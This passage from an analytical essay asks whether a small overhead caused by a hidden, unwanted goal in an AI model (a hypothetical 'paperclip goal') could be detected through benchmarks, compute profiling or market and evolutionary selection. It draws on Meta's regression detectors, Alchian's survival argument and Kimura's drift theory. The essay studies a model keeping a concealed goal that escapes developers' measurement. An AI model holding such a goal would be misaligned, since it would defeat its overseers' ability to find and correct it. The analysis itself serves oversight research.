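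ChatGPT has moved in the other direction, towards non-work use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*). Part of the later change may come from work moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, and its ChatGPT figures exclude Codex. If the hardest requests leave a product, its average success rate rises without any improvement to the product.

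### Benchmarks that change

Even a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can change, because its maintainers fix bugs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, changed 28 of the command-line benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In nine of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as software that the task downloads. Eight gave the agent too little computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

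Most of the agents that the maintainers ran on both versions scored higher on the new one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%, which is dozens of times the overhead. Comparing one system's old score with another's new score would have mostly measured the effect of the repairs.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. Two of the eight were "saturated", meaning that every model in the latest generation of every family solved them in all five attempts. It removed the other six because models refused them, their solutions were public, or they had problems with quality or compatibility.

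Removing saturated tasks makes sense for ranking models, since a task that every model passes doesn't help to rank them, but it changes the scores. On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a system that solves 70 would drop to 69.4% if the maintainers removed two that it always solves. Removal also discards the tasks on which some overheads would be easiest to find. If a goal occasionally leads the system that has it into a bad decision on any kind of work, that system might fail 0.2% of its attempts at tasks that the lean system never fails. Results on such tasks have almost no noise, so about 4,000 attempts by each system would reveal the difference, compared with 840,000 at a 70% success rate. Easy tasks wouldn't reveal an overhead that only uses up compute, because both systems have capacity to spare on them.

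The maintainers now number versions by what a tester has to redo. A change to the first number means running every agent again, a change to the second means regrading the old answers, and a change to the third means old scores still stand. A developer can follow these rules for its own systems, but a buyer who reads scores from different versions usually can't and has to wait until someone reruns the older models.

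Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can also have different mixes of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. Humanities and social science made up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MMLU, though people use both to summarise general ability. The researchers then drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, each with a different mix, and scored 15 open-weight models on them. Changing only how the questions were drawn moved a model's accuracy on English questions by 3.39 points on average. Almost 30% of the pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on arts and sports questions.

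### An overhead that differs by task

So far we have assumed that the system with the overhead is 0.2 points worse at every task. A real overhead would probably reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. If so, the 0.2-point figure depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the system.

A pure compute overhead could be a much larger percentage of some tasks than of others. In Anthropic's June report, work conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Suppose the system uses a fixed number of tokens on its goal in every conversation, equal to 0.2% of the tokens in the median conversation. The overhead is then 1% of an explanation but less than 0.07% of an app. A supplier whose customers mostly want explanations would have a percentage overhead about 15 times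 as large as one whose customers mostly build apps. If the system instead used tokens on its goal at every decision, the overhead might be a similar percentage of both.

Performance losses can also be uneven, and pooling can hide them. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined how training a model to reduce one bias affects its other biases. Results pooled over all contexts showed no side effects, but separate results for ambiguous contexts showed significant deterioration on questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

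When an overhead affects some tasks more than others, its average size also depends on the mix of tasks, because easy traffic dilutes it as it did the benefit of Cursor's semantic search. Suppose a goal lowers scores by 2 points on programming and has no effect elsewhere. When programming is 11% of the work, the average loss is about 0.2 points. When it is 50%, the average loss is a full point, and a test needs only about a twentieth as many tasks to detect it. An overhead that went unnoticed at the start of 2025 might therefore have become noticeable by the end of the year without any change in the system.

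### Reweighting to a fixed mix

The standard remedy for much of this is for the selector to record each task's type, measure success on each type separately, and average the results with the same fixed shares every time. In the first example, the hard tasks' share rose to 51% and the average fell to 69.6%. Success was still 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, so averaging with equal shares gives 70.0%. This method also restores the true order of the lean and costly systems, at 70.0% and 69.8%.

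Reweighting helps even when traffic is already random. At a 70% success rate the variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the gap between easy and hard tasks. Comparing within task types removes that 0.04, which cuts the number of tasks needed to detect the 0.2-point loss from 840,000 to 680,000 per system.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting a benchmark's scores by each domain's share of real use, which a developer can estimate from its logs. In the paper's model, a system's knowledge is a set of scattered points, and errors are larger in the wider gaps between them. A benchmark that samples each gap once understates the average error by half in the simplest case, because users' tasks fall more often in the wide gaps. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) grouped questions by how well a set of models did on them rather than by subject, and used those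 groups to correct a test set that had too many easy questions.

Reweighting to a fixed mix requires more data when that mix differs much from the recorded one. If only 10% of the logged tasks are hard and the fixed mix gives them half the weight, the average depends heavily on a small group of tasks. Detecting the 0.2-point loss would then take about 2.6 million tasks per system instead of 680,000.

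Labels also have to be accurate. The classifier behind *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gets the subject right 87% of the time, which is good enough for describing a benchmark. In the worked example, suppose a classifier labels easy and hard tasks with the same accuracy and errs equally in both directions. When one percentage point of traffic moves from easy to hard tasks, reweighting by its labels removes only 0.22 points of the 0.4-point fall, leaving 0.18 points, almost as much as the overhead.

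Even when every label is correct, tasks with the same label can differ. Anthropic's January report classifies work by O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks, and notes that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking a whole codebase. On the API, the success rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. If 1.3% of traffic moved from short tasks to long ones under the same label, the average success rate would drop by 0.2 percentage points, and reweighting by label would not account for it.

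Finer categories help, but the answer then depends on which ones the analyst chooses. In Anthropic's March report, conversations of people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 points more likely to succeed than those of newer users. The lead shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after it also allowed for model, country and type of use. All three estimates support the conclusion that experienced users do better, but they differ from one another by 5 to 10 times the overhead. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* corrected a set of puzzles and recalculated its old scores using the mix of puzzles in the corrected set. It still called the comparison approximate, since the old models hadn't been rerun on the corrected puzzles.

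New kinds of work are harder still, because there is no earlier success rate to put into the average. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about making, analysing or finding multimedia grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT use after the company released a new image model in April 2026. A selector who keeps the old mix has to leave these messages out, and one who adds them can't say how the previous system would have done on them. The old mix also describes what customers want less well over time. A buyer on OpenRouter who still gave programming its early-2025 weight of 11% at the end of that year would compare systems accurately, but on a mix of work that no longer matched the marketplace's.

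## Costs that can be metered directly

Compute is easier to measure than benchmark scores, ratings or sales, which all depend on what work a system received and how well it did. Software can record which operations a machine performs and how long they take, so a selector who pays for the machines can look for an overhead in compute use instead of in the results. Meta has done this with its own software for years, and it finds increases in compute use far smaller than 0.2%.

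### How Meta finds a rise of 0.005%

Meta runs its services on millions of servers, and its engineers make thousands of code changes a day. A change that makes the software use more resources is called a regression. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta finds regressions in live services. The system monitors about 800,000 series of measurements and can detect a 0.005% increase in a service's CPU use.

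Many regressions are this small. FrontFaaS, the platform that runs Meta's PHP code on more than half a million servers, has about 800 a year, with a median size of 0.048%. About a tenth are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and those 80 or so would together have wasted around 4,000 servers.

FBDetect starts by collecting stack traces. A program consists of subroutines, blocks of code that call one another, and a stack trace lists the chain of subroutines running at one instant. Each FrontFaaS server records about one trace a minute. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 traces, FBDetect attributes 8% of the CPU time to it, including the time of any subroutines it calls. Sampling once per second, the highest rate Meta uses, slowed a Python test program by only 0.8%.

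FBDetect then looks for changes in each subroutine's share. The smallest change it can reliably detect follows the rule

Δ ∝ √(σ²/n),

where σ² is the variance of the measurements and n is the number of samples taken after the change. This is the same relationship as in the sample-size formula for benchmarks and A/B tests. A large fleet makes n large, but Yoon and colleagues estimate that fleet size alone would not be enough. Even Meta would need weeks to years to collect enough samples, so FBDetect also has to reduce σ².

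Measuring parts of a program instead of the whole makes small increases in CPU use easier to detect. Suppose a code change raises a service's total CPU use by 0.005%, and the entire increase is in one subroutine that used 0.1% of the CPU. That subroutine now uses 0.105%, which is 5% more than before. A 5% rise is much easier to see, and measuring the subroutine separately excludes most of the noise from the rest of the program.

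In a simplified model, a program has k independent subroutines of equal size. Each has 1/k of the program's variance, so the smallest detectable change is √k times smaller in a subroutine than in the whole program. The typical FrontFaaS subroutine uses 0.0083% of the CPU, so k would be about 12,000 and √k about 110. Real subroutines are not independent or equal in size, but Yoon and colleagues report that their methods cut the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

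Most apparent increases are false alarms. In one month, FBDetect's first step found 3.96 million shifts in FrontFaaS's measurements. Across Meta's services, about 99.7% of such shifts go away on their own because they come from server failures, maintenance or bursts of traffic. FBDetect therefore checks whether an increase lasts, monitoring the smallest ones for up to ten hours. It also removes regular daily patterns and merges alerts that have the same cause.

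Measuring subroutines separately can cause false alarms. When an engineer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second uses more compute and the first uses less, while the total stays the same. FBDetect therefore checks the combined compute use of related subroutines and drops the alert if the total has hardly changed. This step removes about a third of the alerts that reach it.

The last step is to find the cause. FBDetect lists the code changes released just before the increase and estimates how much of the increase each could explain. For example, a subroutine's share of CPU time might rise from 9% to 14%, with four of those five percentage points coming from traces that include code modified in one change. That change would account for 80% of the regression and rank near the top of the list.

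FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS that month. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70, judging 49 real and 21 false alarms. Fifteen of the false alarms came from code that had moved. FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217, and developers confirmed 71 of those. Nobody knows how many tiny regressions it missed, since developers would be unlikely to notice them either.

Smaller services have higher thresholds. Invoicer, which produces Meta's bills, runs on 16 servers. Each server records one trace a second, for a total of 1.4 million a day, and FBDetect compares one day with the previous two weeks. That is enough data to detect an increase of 0.5%, but not one of 0.2%. By the square-root rule, detecting a 0.2% increase would take about six times as many traces, or about six days of data.

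By the same rule, the share of compute lost to undetectable regressions should fall as a company grows. A fleet four times as large produces four times as many samples, which halves the threshold. The share of the fleet wasted also halves, although the number of wasted servers doubles.

### Tests before release, and repairs by AI agents

Meta also tests many changes before they reach live services. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that records real requests and replays them to both the old and new versions of a program. This is a paired comparison, like giving two AI systems the same benchmark tasks.

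The machines add noise, because even servers of the same type run at slightly different speeds. Chow and colleagues analysed millions of test records to find which differences matter. On a CPU benchmark, server type, CPU design and kernel version explained 87% of the variance, while memory speed hardly mattered. ServiceLab therefore runs both versions on machines that match in the important respects, and by default repeats each FrontFaaS comparison 25 times.

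ServiceLab can detect a regression of 0.01% on FrontFaaS, and the median regression it found there was 0.14%. To choose a statistical method, it compares a program with an identical copy to measure how often each method raises a false alarm, then with an artificially slowed copy to measure how often each method misses a regression. In practice, about 21% of the FrontFaaS alerts were false. ServiceLab missed about 32% of regressions, judging by what Meta's monitoring of live services later found.

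Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* that Meta needs both ServiceLab and FBDetect. ServiceLab's tests before release can't reproduce the full scale and complexity of the live services, so FBDetect catches some of the regressions they miss.

Few teams need a threshold of 0.01%. Of the 413 other uses of ServiceLab that set a relative threshold, half set it at 5% or higher. The platform that serves Meta's machine learning models also has a 5% threshold, which is 25 times the overhead in question. ServiceLab tests the platform by raising the number of requests until the service misses its performance targets, so the test measures the whole service rather than a single subroutine.

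According to Meta, when engineers found a regression, they used to either undo the change that caused it, which slowed their work, or ignore the regression. In 2026 the company described an AI agent that writes a fix. The agent looks up which subroutines became slower and which lines of code changed, applies advice written by experienced engineers, and sends the proposed fix to the author of the original change for review.

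Meta estimates that automated diagnosis can reduce about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. The time saved matters most for the smallest regressions. A 0.005% increase across half a million servers wastes 25 servers, which may not justify ten hours of an engineer's time but could easily justify half an hour. FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week, too many for engineers to investigate by hand.

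### Separable and diffuse overheads

FBDetect works well because a regression usually comes from a particular piece of code, starts on a particular day and goes away when someone changes that code. Only some of the overheads that come from a system's goals have these properties.

An overhead is separable if it comes from a step or a piece of text that the developer can remove without changing the rest of the system. For example, if every prompt includes a 40-token instruction stating a goal, and the average prompt has 20,000 tokens, the instruction is 0.2% of the input. The developer can work this out by counting tokens, without running an experiment.

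An extra model call is just as easy to count. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, a separate model that checks content against the company's safety policies. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, 80 times the overhead in question. OpenAI knowingly accepted this because it wanted strict checks while it learned about the risks of a new model. To reduce the compute needed, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content needs the full review.

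So a selector can measure a cost exactly and still choose to keep it. Measuring compute also doesn't show the effect on quality. Anthropic's length limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered one evaluation score by 3%, but it would probably have looked like a saving if only compute had been measured.

A diffuse overhead is spread through the model's weights. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, so the same policies can be applied as a separate step in one system and built into the weights of another. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats goals as diffuse. It describes a goal as "physically embedded in a learned ontology", the system's own way of dividing up the world, although its phrase "translation layer" sounds like a component that an engineer could time.

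The computation that such a goal uses can't be measured separately. To produce each token, a language model runs a sequence of large matrix operations. Which operations run depends mainly on the model's architecture and the length of the text, and hardly at all on what the weights have learned. If two models had the same architecture and only one had the goal of making paperclips, a profiler would show nearly the same operations for both.

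The overhead could still show up indirectly as worse results, a need for a larger model, or longer reasoning. If the model wrote openly about paperclips in its reasoning, the developer could search for those passages and count the tokens. Otherwise the developer would see only that some answers were long.

Measuring subroutines separately doesn't help detect a diffuse overhead. In the simplified model of k equal subroutines, each has 1/√k of the program's noise. If one subroutine contains the whole overhead, the increase is √k times easier to detect there than in the whole program. If the overhead is spread evenly, each subroutine has only 1/k of the increase, which makes it √k times harder to detect. With 1,000 subroutines, detecting the concentrated overhead takes a thousandth as many samples as measuring the whole program, and detecting the diffuse one takes a thousand times as many. Adding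 the subroutine measurements together only gives back the measurement of the whole.

Profilers for language models face a related problem. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba looks for wasted computation in the models it serves, and points out that a detector that looks for departures from normal may overlook an inefficiency that has always been there. A goal acquired in training is in the model from its first day of service, so there is no earlier period when the model used less computation to compare it with.

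Herschel gets around this in two ways. First, it checks for known kinds of waste, such as computing a result that nothing uses. It found at least one of these in 23% of about 17,000 recordings, and removing one unused computation cut the wait for the first token by about 6% on short prompts. Second, Herschel compares each operation with the fastest speed the hardware allows. One operation, at its most common input size, reached only 14.7% of that speed.

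Neither method would find a paperclip goal, because the goal's computation would take place inside the same matrix operations as everything else, and the results of those operations would all be used. Also, no one knows the minimum compute needed to write a good legal brief or fix a bug, so a developer can't say how far above it a model is.

The overhead of measuring is a smaller obstacle. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of detailed GPU profilers at 5% to 30%. The system it describes, which runs all the time on Tencent's training clusters, adds less than 2%, but that could still be ten times the overhead a developer is looking for. A profiler doesn't have to run all the time, though. Herschel slows the model's output by up to 7% while recording and typically records for 30 seconds, so using it once a day would slow the service by about 0.002% on average.

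If a developer had a lean version of a system, comparing the total compute of the two could reveal even a diffuse overhead. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting a 0.2% difference would take 4 million × (σ/μ)² tasks per system, where σ is the standard deviation of compute per task and μ is its mean. If σ and μ are about equal, a service with 10 million tasks a day could finish the test in a day. As with live experiments, though, the developer has no lean version of the same model, and any substitute would probably differ in answer length by much more than 0.2%.

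### The price of a 0.2% overhead

In the first form of the running example, the overhead is only extra compute. For a developer whose compute bill would otherwise be $1 billion a year, a 0.2% overhead adds $2 million a year.

That is enough to pay several engineers, so a developer of this size has a reason to remove the overhead. Deleting an unnecessary instruction or model call might take a day, plus some testing. Even an overhead of 0.005%, the smallest that FBDetect detects, would cost $50,000 a year at this scale.

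Removing a diffuse overhead is less worthwhile. The developer would have to train the model further, which could make it worse in other ways, and the randomness of training would make a 0.2% change hard to confirm. A saving of $2 million a year might not cover the cost of the work, even before counting the risk.

The developer knows its total bill to the cent, but no one will notice a 0.2% overhead from it, because the total also depends on how many people use the service, what they ask for and what the hardware costs. If use grows by 1% a week, growth adds that much to the bill in less than a day and a half. The overhead still reduces the developer's profit, or raises its prices by an amount few buyers would respond to.

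### Many small costs together

A system could have many overheads of this size. Fifty overheads of 0.2% each add up to 10%, or about 10.5% if they compound. On the $1 billion bill, that is at least $100 million a year.

Chow and colleagues found that the regressions of less than 1% that ServiceLab caught on Meta's FrontFaaS over five years added up to 545%, equivalent to more than 2 million machines. About 2,700 regressions of 0.2% would produce the same total. Not all of it was waste, because developers accepted some of the increases, for instance when a new feature needed more resources.

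Fifty overheads are also much easier to detect together than separately. If each is a direct loss of 0.2 percentage points, the system with all fifty completes 60% of its tasks instead of 70%. Detecting the combined loss requires about 340 tasks per system by the sample-size formula, compared with 840,000 for any single overhead.

If the fifty are separable, the developer can measure their total effect by switching them all off. To find which ones are responsible, the developer could switch off half of them at a time, then half of whichever group has the larger effect. ServiceLab uses a similar method, called bisection, to trace regressions in the software that runs FrontFaaS's code.

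Bisection works well if a few items cause most of the overhead. Some single savings are large. Meta (2025) credits its profiling service, Strobelight, with one worth an estimated 15,000 servers a year, nearly four times the combined waste from FrontFaaS's smallest regressions. But if all fifty overheads are equal, the two halves of each split add about the same overhead, and each further halving needs four times as many tasks. The first split, into two groups of 25, needs about 1,300 tasks per version, and separating one overhead from the rest still takes 840,000 tasks per version.

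A developer could also reduce the total overhead without identifying which additions cause it, by removing every addition that nobody can show to be useful. This would get rid of all fifty overheads at once, but it would also remove additions with real benefits too small to measure. OpenAI could keep its safety checks under this rule if it could point to the harmful content they block, but it might have to remove an instruction that makes answers slightly clearer.

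If the overheads are in the weights, the developer can't switch them off and can only replace the whole model. A rival model without any of the fifty overheads would do about 10% better, other things being equal, and even a small test would show the difference. A developer or buyer who switched to it would get rid of the paperclip goal along with the other 49 overheads, without learning that the goal was there.

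A mixture of the two kinds is probably more realistic. Suppose 49 of the overheads are in the software around the model and the paperclip goal is in the weights. Engineers, or agents like Meta's, could find and fix the 49 one at a time, because each is in a specific piece of code. They would recover almost all of the 10%, leaving the goal's 0.2% overhead.

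## How a cost nobody notices can still be selected against

Whether anyone can detect an overhead is a separate question from whether it changes which systems spread. If a goal in a model's weights reduces performance by 0.2%, the reduction is usually too small to detect. It can still affect which systems spread, just as a slightly bent coin lands on one side more often even if nobody has tossed it enough times to find out.

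### Always taking the higher score

Imagine a developer who scores the lean and costly systems on a benchmark and keeps whichever scores higher, however small the lead. The measured difference is the true difference δ plus noise, and the noise has a standard error SE. The lean system wins whenever the measured difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(lean wins) = Φ(δ/SE),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lands no more than z standard deviations above its mean. If the systems are equally good, δ is zero and each wins half the time.

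With 500 tasks attempted once by each system and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error is √(2 × 0.21/500), or 2.9 points. A loss of 0.2 points is then 0.069 standard errors, and the lean system wins 52.8% of comparisons. (A coin toss settles the 3% or so that end in a tie.)

This advantage is too small to detect in a single test. The lean system gets a statistically significant lead in 2.9% of tests and the other in 2.1%, while two identical systems would each get one in 2.5%. Someone who recorded only which system won each test would need about 2,600 such tests to establish that the wins weren't evenly split.

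| Tasks per system | Lean system scores higher | Lean system has a significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 840,000 | 99.8% | 81% |

At 100,000 tasks, most analysts would call the result inconclusive, but the system with the higher score is still the better one about five times out of six.

A 2.8-point lower chance of winning adds up if systems compete repeatedly. Suppose a developer keeps a pool of 100 systems, half of them costly. In each round it pairs them at random, gives each pair a fresh 500-task test and replaces the loser with a copy of the winner. When costly systems are rare, each one nearly always meets a lean one, so it leaves 2 × 0.472, or about 0.945, copies on average. Its selection coefficient (s), the relative advantage or disadvantage of a variant in one round of selection, is therefore −5.5%. That is far larger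 than the 0.2-point loss that causes it, because the winner is copied and the loser removed however small the difference in their scores.

At that rate, the costly systems' share falls from half to about 1% in some 80 rounds. At 50,000 attempts a round, the pool makes about 4 million attempts in that time, more than the 1.7 million that a direct test of the two systems would need. Nobody has to combine the results, because each round's winners go on to the next and the effect accumulates in the systems' shares. This works only if the errors in different comparisons are independent, a condition that matters a great deal once there are many competitors.

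In a single contest, the system with the overhead has a 47.2% chance of winning. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a system with a simple, rigid goal might need to win only once, if it could then permanently shut out its rivals. The essay replies that holding such a position would require ever more intelligence. But an overhead this small would hardly have affected which system gained that position.

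### Keeping the current system unless the lead is clear

If the developer follows the conventional rule and switches only for a statistically significant lead, a system without the overhead would replace one with it in 2.9% of 500-task tests, and the reverse would happen in 2.1%. The first system would typically stay in use for dozens of tests, so which system came first matters much more than the overhead.

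The strict rule favours the lean system more in the very long run, because its high threshold reduces mistaken switches by a larger proportion than correct ones. If the developer retested the same pair forever, the lean system would be in place about 58% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a developer who always took the higher score. But no developer retests the same two models hundreds of times, since new models soon replace both.

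Some selectors ignore small gaps on purpose, in line with Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points. A buyer might treat any gap under 3 points as a tie and break ties on something unrelated to the overhead, such as which salesperson called first. On 500 tasks, this buyer would still choose the lean system 51.6% of the time, because noise sometimes brings the measured gap close to 3 points, where the lean system's 0.2-point advantage can push it past the cut-off.

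With a perfect benchmark, the lean system would lose even this advantage. The buyer would measure a gap of exactly 0.2 points every time, treat it as a tie, and choose the lean system half the time. Better measurement can therefore reduce selection against a small overhead when buyers tolerate small differences.

### Profit and survival

A market can select between suppliers even if nobody scores their systems. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists didn't need to assume that firms know how to maximise profit, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

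Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, though none of the travellers planned anything. Similarly, if wages rise, every businessman might tell an interviewer that he hadn't adjusted his workforce, yet firms that happened to use less labour would have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm would then use less labour, even if no firm had changed its methods.

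The same reasoning applies to an unwanted goal in a model. The goal slightly raises the supplier's compute bill, which reduces its profits even if the supplier doesn't know why. In this respect, the earlier points about benchmarks and complaints don't undermine the selection argument.

The effect can be small. Suppose the supplier with the $1 billion compute bill has $2 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit. Its $2 million overhead is 1% of profit. If the supplier grows by reinvesting its profits, and would have grown by 20% a year without this overhead, it grows by 19.8% instead. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size without this overhead is 1.7% larger, and it would take more than 400 years for the rival to become twice as large as the supplier.

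Other influences on growth easily outweigh a gap of 0.2 points a year. If each supplier's annual growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lean supplier grows faster in 50.3% of years and has about a 51% chance of being ahead after a decade. The standard deviation is probably higher for young AI companies, whose sales can double in a year when a new model does well and stall when a competitor releases a better one.

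Alchian's test for survival is whether a firm makes a profit, which is easier than maximizing it. An overhead matters for survival mainly to firms near break-even. If suppliers' profit margins were spread evenly between −10% and 30% of revenue, an overhead of 0.1% of revenue would push one supplier in 400 from profit into loss. Even that supplier might carry on for years if its investors covered the losses.

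Alchian also thought luck played a large role, and that it would matter more as the world became more uncertain. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence that a firm does anything better than its rivals.

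In Alchian's account, imitation is the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which feature caused the success. If a supplier with the paperclip goal did well because of a good sales team, rivals might also copy its training methods and so pick up the goal.

Survival also doesn't always favour the most profitable policy. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews attempts to formalise Alchian's argument, including work by Dutta and Radner, who found that survival doesn't favour firms that maximise expected profit. A firm that pays its owners as much as possible keeps less cash for bad years, and eventually it faces several in a row. A high-cost supplier with a large cash reserve could easily outlast a low-cost supplier without one.

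### Why small mistakes are cheap

A different argument from economics explains why firms might leave a small inefficiency alone. Akerlof and Yellen (1985), in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle*, started from the fact that profit is flat near its maximum. If x* is the best price and x is the price a firm charges, the profit it gives up is roughly

loss ≈ ½k(x − x*)²,

where k measures how sharply profit curves around its peak. Because the error is squared, small errors cost very little. If a price that is 10% off costs a firm 1% of its profit, a price that is 1% off costs only 0.01%.

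A firm that keeps its old price after demand changes loses little, so it has little reason to correct the price. Akerlof and Yellen called such behaviour near-rational. They were interested in it because its effects on the whole economy can be much larger than the loss to any one firm. In their model, the effects are large enough for a change in the money supply to affect output and employment.

Some goals might barely lower an AI system's performance for the same reason. Suppose an agent does best when it uses 10% of its compute to check its own work, and that using 20% would lower its success rate by one point. A goal that shifted the figure to 11% would lower success by only about 0.01 points. The system without the goal would then win 50.1% of 500-task comparisons. A goal could noticeably change what a system does with little effect on its performance, as long as it only affected choices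 between almost equally good alternatives.

The argument doesn't cover overheads like the translation layer in the selection essay, which uses compute that does nothing else. The layer's cost is proportional to its size, so halving it only halves the cost, rather than cutting it by three quarters as halving an error in a price would.

Akerlof and Yellen also explain only why a firm wouldn't bother to correct a mistake. In Alchian's account, the market selects among firms whether or not they try to correct their mistakes, so a near-rational firm escapes selection only if its loss is too small to change its chance of survival. Population geneticists have an exact way to define how small that is.

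### Drift and near neutrality

A gene variant can spread without being useful, because some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck. This chance change in a variant's share of the population is called drift. In a finite population with no new mutations, drift and selection eventually cause every variant either to disappear or to reach fixation, meaning that every individual has it.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability of fixation by treating a variant's share, x, as a quantity that moves at random with a slight bias. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the average change per generation is M = s·x(1 − x), and the variance of that change is V = x(1 − x)/Ne. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Let u(x) be the probability of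 fixation from a share of x. It doesn't change on average from one generation to the next, so

M·u′(x) + ½V·u″(x) = 0.

The x(1 − x) terms cancel, which leaves u″ = −2Ne·s·u′. The slope of u is therefore proportional to e^(−2Ne·s·x). Adding up the slope from 0 to the starting share p, and scaling it so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, gives

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)).

Kimura wrote the formula mainly for organisms with two copies of each gene, which replaces each 2 with a 4.

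If the selective advantage s is zero, a variant's chance of taking over, u(p), equals its current share p, so a neutral variant with a 20% share has a 20% chance. A single copy of a useful variant in a large population has a chance of about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage is lost about 98% of the time, usually in the first few generations, when so few copies exist that bad luck can eliminate them all.

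If s for a harmful variant is much smaller than 1/Ne, the exponents are close to zero and u(p) is almost p, as it would be for a neutral variant. If s is much larger than 1/Ne, the chance of fixation falls roughly exponentially as s increases. *Longevity and the drift barrier*, a paper on the evolution of ageing, gives the usual rule that a harmful mutation can spread through a population when |s| < 1/Ne. In an infinite population, no harmful mutation could spread, however slight the harm.

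Kimura argued in 1968 that most changes in proteins and DNA over evolutionary time were neutral. In 1973 Tomoko Ohta, in *Slightly Deleterious Mutant Substitutions in Evolution*, proposed that many were slightly harmful instead. Neutral theory predicted that species with short generations would accumulate changes faster per year, but their proteins seemed to change at about the same rate as those of other species. Ohta pointed out that species with short generations also tend to have large populations, where selection removes more of the slightly harmful mutations, and this roughly cancels the effect of short generations.

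The formula applies without adjustment to the pool of 100 systems, because the random pairing produces the same amount of drift as Kimura's model. Ne is 100 and the threshold is 1%. The variant starts with half the pool, as in the simulations in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, so a neutral variant has a 50% chance of fixation.

A supplier with a 0.2% larger compute bill falls on the nearly neutral side of the threshold. Its slower growth corresponds to an s of about −0.2% a year. In a pool of 100 with that disadvantage per round, the costly variant takes over the pool 45% of the time, because drift mostly determines the outcome.

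When the developer always takes the higher score, a direct loss of 0.2 points gives s = −5.5%, and the variant with this loss takes over in 0.4% of cases. If it had started as a single copy, its chance of taking over would have been about one in 500,000, compared with one in 100 for a neutral variant.

No single 500-task test can detect either overhead. Whether a variant is nearly neutral depends on s and Ne, and s depends on how the selector turns a difference into a decision. An overhead can therefore be too small to measure without being nearly neutral. But if the overhead only takes 0.2% of a fixed compute budget, which lowers success by 0.014 points in the running example, the same pairing scheme gives an s of about −0.4%, and the overhead would be nearly neutral.

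### How far the comparison with genes holds

The comparison replaces each term from genetics with a counterpart among AI systems:

| In population genetics | Among AI systems |
|---|---|
| Individual | A system in use, or the company that supplies it |
| Gene variant | The goal that causes the overhead |
| Reproduction | A decision to keep, copy or build on a system |
| Generation | One round of such decisions |
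| Selection coefficient s | The change in a system's chance of being kept or copied because of the overhead |
| Drift | Wins and losses due to noisy tests, fashion, sales or luck |
| Effective population size Ne | Roughly, the number of independent decisions in a round |

The last row is the least certain. Buyers who all read the same leaderboard don't decide independently, so Ne can be far below the number of buyers or systems.

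The formula also assumes that s stays constant. Kimura showed that if a variant's advantage varies randomly from one generation to the next, and the variance is more than twice the average advantage, even a very large population can lose the variant. Suppose the lean system has an average advantage of 0.2% per round, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points because some rounds happen to suit it and others don't. By Kimura's result, a lean variant that starts with 1% of a huge population takes over only about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral variant.

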